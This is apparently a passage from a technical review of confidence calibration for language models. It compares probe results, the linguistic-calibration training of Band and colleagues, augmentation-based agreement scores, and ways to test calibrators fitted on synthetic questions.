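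The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe that reads the hidden state after the answer. The last column gives the Brier score from always predicting a confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary probe | ECE, dropout probe | Brier, ordinary | Brier, dropout | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.9% | 0.054 | 0.199 | 0.064 | 0.099 | 0.066 |
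| MMLU-Pro, science subjects | 36.6% | 0.455 | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.232 |
| GPQA | 24.7% | 0.551 | 0.179 | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.186 |

The ordinary probe is well calibrated on questions like its training data but useless on hard ones. Dropout fixes much of this but makes the probe considerably worse on easy questions. Across three models, two hard benchmarks and two kinds of probe, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 cases but lowered AUROC in six. The gain comes mostly from lower average confidence, and on GPQA a constant confidence would still have done better.

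### Synthetic queries with human-written keys

An older approach generates only part of the question. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, wanted Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with calibrated statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". No dataset labels such paragraphs, so they built the supervision from TriviaQA:

1. Take a question and its human-written answer.
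2. Have a language model turn the question into an open-ended request for a paragraph on the topic.
3. Have Llama write the paragraph.
4. Have a reader, in training a smaller model, use the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question.
5. Reward Llama with the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

This reward is a proper scoring rule. Before this stage, Band and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to express confidence, using summaries of many sampled paragraphs in which each claim's confidence was based on how often it appeared among them.

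The trained model had a much lower ECE than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and was at least as accurate. This held with human readers on TriviaQA and with simulated readers on other question sets, including science exams and biomedical questions written by experts. It also held for individual claims in biographies, a task the model wasn't trained on. The result is encouraging for synthetic requests but provides little evidence about synthetic answer keys, since every answer in the training data came from TriviaQA. *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) adapts the setup to retrieved documents, labeling them by whether a decision based on them answers the question correctly. The self-calibration method of Huang and colleagues instead combines existing questions with generated confidence targets.

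### Altered copies as a confidence score

Altered questions can also supply the confidence score itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues made several altered copies of each question and used the agreement rate among the answers as the confidence score (*The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs*, 2025). The baseline, ordinary sampling, repeats the original question. The table gives ECE averaged over Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The last column also covers questions on common sense and professional law.

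| How the copies differ | GSM8K | All three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ordinary sampling) | 0.115 | 0.252 |
| Synonyms | 0.062 | 0.217 |
| Random words deleted | 0.099 | 0.212 |
| Random mix of simple edits | 0.066 | 0.201 |
| Translated into another language and back | 0.075 | 0.251 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.583 | 0.471 |

(Wang and colleagues give 0.060 for synonyms on GSM8K in their text, but their results for the three models average 0.062.)

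They conclude that copies should be as varied as possible while keeping the meaning. The case for variety is less certain than the table suggests, because these models were overconfident and damaging the question tends to reduce agreement on right and wrong answers alike. That can lower ECE without making the score more informative. Average confidence in wrong law answers did fall from 0.84 to 0.72 with the random mix, but the study reports neither AUROC nor the Brier score.

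Wang and colleagues describe paraphrasing as hard to control, and on GSM8K a small change in wording can change the correct answer. A developer who paraphrases benchmark questions but keeps the original answer key therefore risks adding wrong labels to the calibration set.

### Testing a synthetic calibration set

Few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, appear to have fitted calibrators on model-written questions and tested them directly on human-written ones. An informative test would fit the same calibrator once on synthetic questions and once on a few dozen real ones, then compare both versions with a constant confidence score on new real questions. People would also need to check the synthetic answer key, to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of a difference in difficulty.

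Some generators have a difficulty setting. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026), for example, used iGSM to make problems with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 operations. Before collecting real labels, a developer could fit a separate map at each setting and compare them. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to 85% accuracy at one setting and 40% at another, the score doesn't track difficulty, and the calibrated confidence will depend on the setting chosen. Choosing the setting whose average confidence matches that of the real questions would not be safe, since Llama's average confidence hardly differed between GSM8K and GSMHard. If the maps agree, the synthetic set is more promising, but real questions can differ in ways other than the number of operations, so the developer still needs some real labels to check the result.
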